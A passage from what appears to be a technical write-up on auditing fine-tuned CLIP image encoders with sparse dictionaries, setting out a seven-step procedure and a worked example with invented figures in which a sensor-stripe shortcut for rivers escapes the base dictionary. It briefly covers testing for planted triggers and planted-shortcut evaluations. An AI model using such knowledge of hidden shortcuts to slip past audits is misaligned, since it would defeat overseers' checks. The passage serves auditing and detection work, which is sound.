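For adaptation that changes the image encoder, a reasonable audit would go as follows, using images from the domain where the model will operate:

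1. Measure FVU for the base dictionary on both models' activations. Repeat after giving the two sets of activations the same average, and measure accuracy when reconstructions replace the activations.
2. Measure feature overlap between the base and adapted models. For a noise floor, repeat the fine-tuning with another random seed and measure the overlap between the two runs.
3. For each class, list the latents that move between the high and low groups, and record changes in their strength. Set aside those that change in the same way for every class.
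4. Subtract the listed latents' contributions from the adapted model's activations, leaving the residual in place. Compare the loss of accuracy with that from random latents that fire equally often and equally strongly.
5. Train a new dictionary on the adapted model and match it to one trained on the base model with the same images. Compare the share of unmatched latents with the share for two base dictionaries that differ only in their random start.
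6. For unmatched latents that affect predictions, train a probe on the base model to see whether the information was already there.
7. Report what remains unexplained, and test separately for planted triggers.

A crosscoder could replace the separate dictionaries, preferably one that reserves latents for differences, such as Kassem and colleagues' crosscoder. For CoOp or a linear probe, comparing image activations is pointless, and the reviewer should examine the class vectors instead. Keeping or reverting parts of the weight update can help locate a change in the network, but it doesn't identify the concept.

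Nobody seems to have tested this whole procedure. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) validated its method of comparing vision models on pairs with known conceptual differences, which suggests a way to run such a test. One could give reviewers a set of fine-tuned models, some with a planted shortcut. Half of the reviewers would get a dictionary, and the others would use probes and ordinary test images.

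### A case like EuroSAT

Suppose a developer fully fine-tunes CLIP to recognise ten types of land from satellite images, and accuracy rises from 62% to 96%. These numbers are invented. The model's reviewer doesn't know that most of the training images of rivers came from a sensor that leaves faint stripes.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| FVU of the base dictionary | 0.20 for base CLIP on ImageNet, 0.45 for base CLIP on satellite images, 0.60 for the adapted model on satellite images |
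| Feature overlap | 0.50 between base and adapted models, 0.75 between two fine-tuning runs |
| Newly active latents for rivers | Six, of which four are newly active for every class |
| Removing the other two, for blue and winding lines | River accuracy falls by 4 points, against 1 for matched random latents |
| Accuracy using the base dictionary's reconstructions | 71% |
| Unmatched latents in the new dictionary | 40%, against 35% between two base dictionaries |
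| Removing one unmatched latent, for faint stripes | River accuracy falls by 30 points, against 1 for matched random latents |
| Probe for the stripe latent on base CLIP | AUROC of 0.97 on new images |
| Accuracy using the new dictionary's reconstructions | 93% |

The base dictionary, trained on everyday photographs, has no latent for sensor stripes, the model's most important cue for rivers. A reviewer with only this dictionary would find latents for blue and winding lines, which the model does use, and confirm that removing them hurts river accuracy. The reviewer would then conclude that the model recognises rivers for sensible reasons.

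Accuracy falls from 96% to 71% with reconstructed activations, which means the dictionary's reconstruction misses much of what the model uses. A reviewer could also attribute too much of the change to fine-tuning, since more than half of the rise in FVU from 0.20 to 0.60 comes from switching to satellite images, before any change to the model.

The stripes appear in the new dictionary but are not a new concept, because the probe can already detect them in base CLIP. They were presumably too faint or too rare there for the base dictionary to include. The other unmatched latents are not all new, because 35% would have no match even without fine-tuning.

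The reviewer should then confirm the shortcut on images by adding stripes to pictures of forests and testing the model on rivers photographed by another sensor. If the model labels the striped forests as rivers, the developer has a problem to fix, whether or not fine-tuning created the concept. The audit report should also state that the new dictionary's reconstructions reduce accuracy by three points, that nobody examined the unmatched latents, and that the test images and the search for faint patterns may have missed some triggers.
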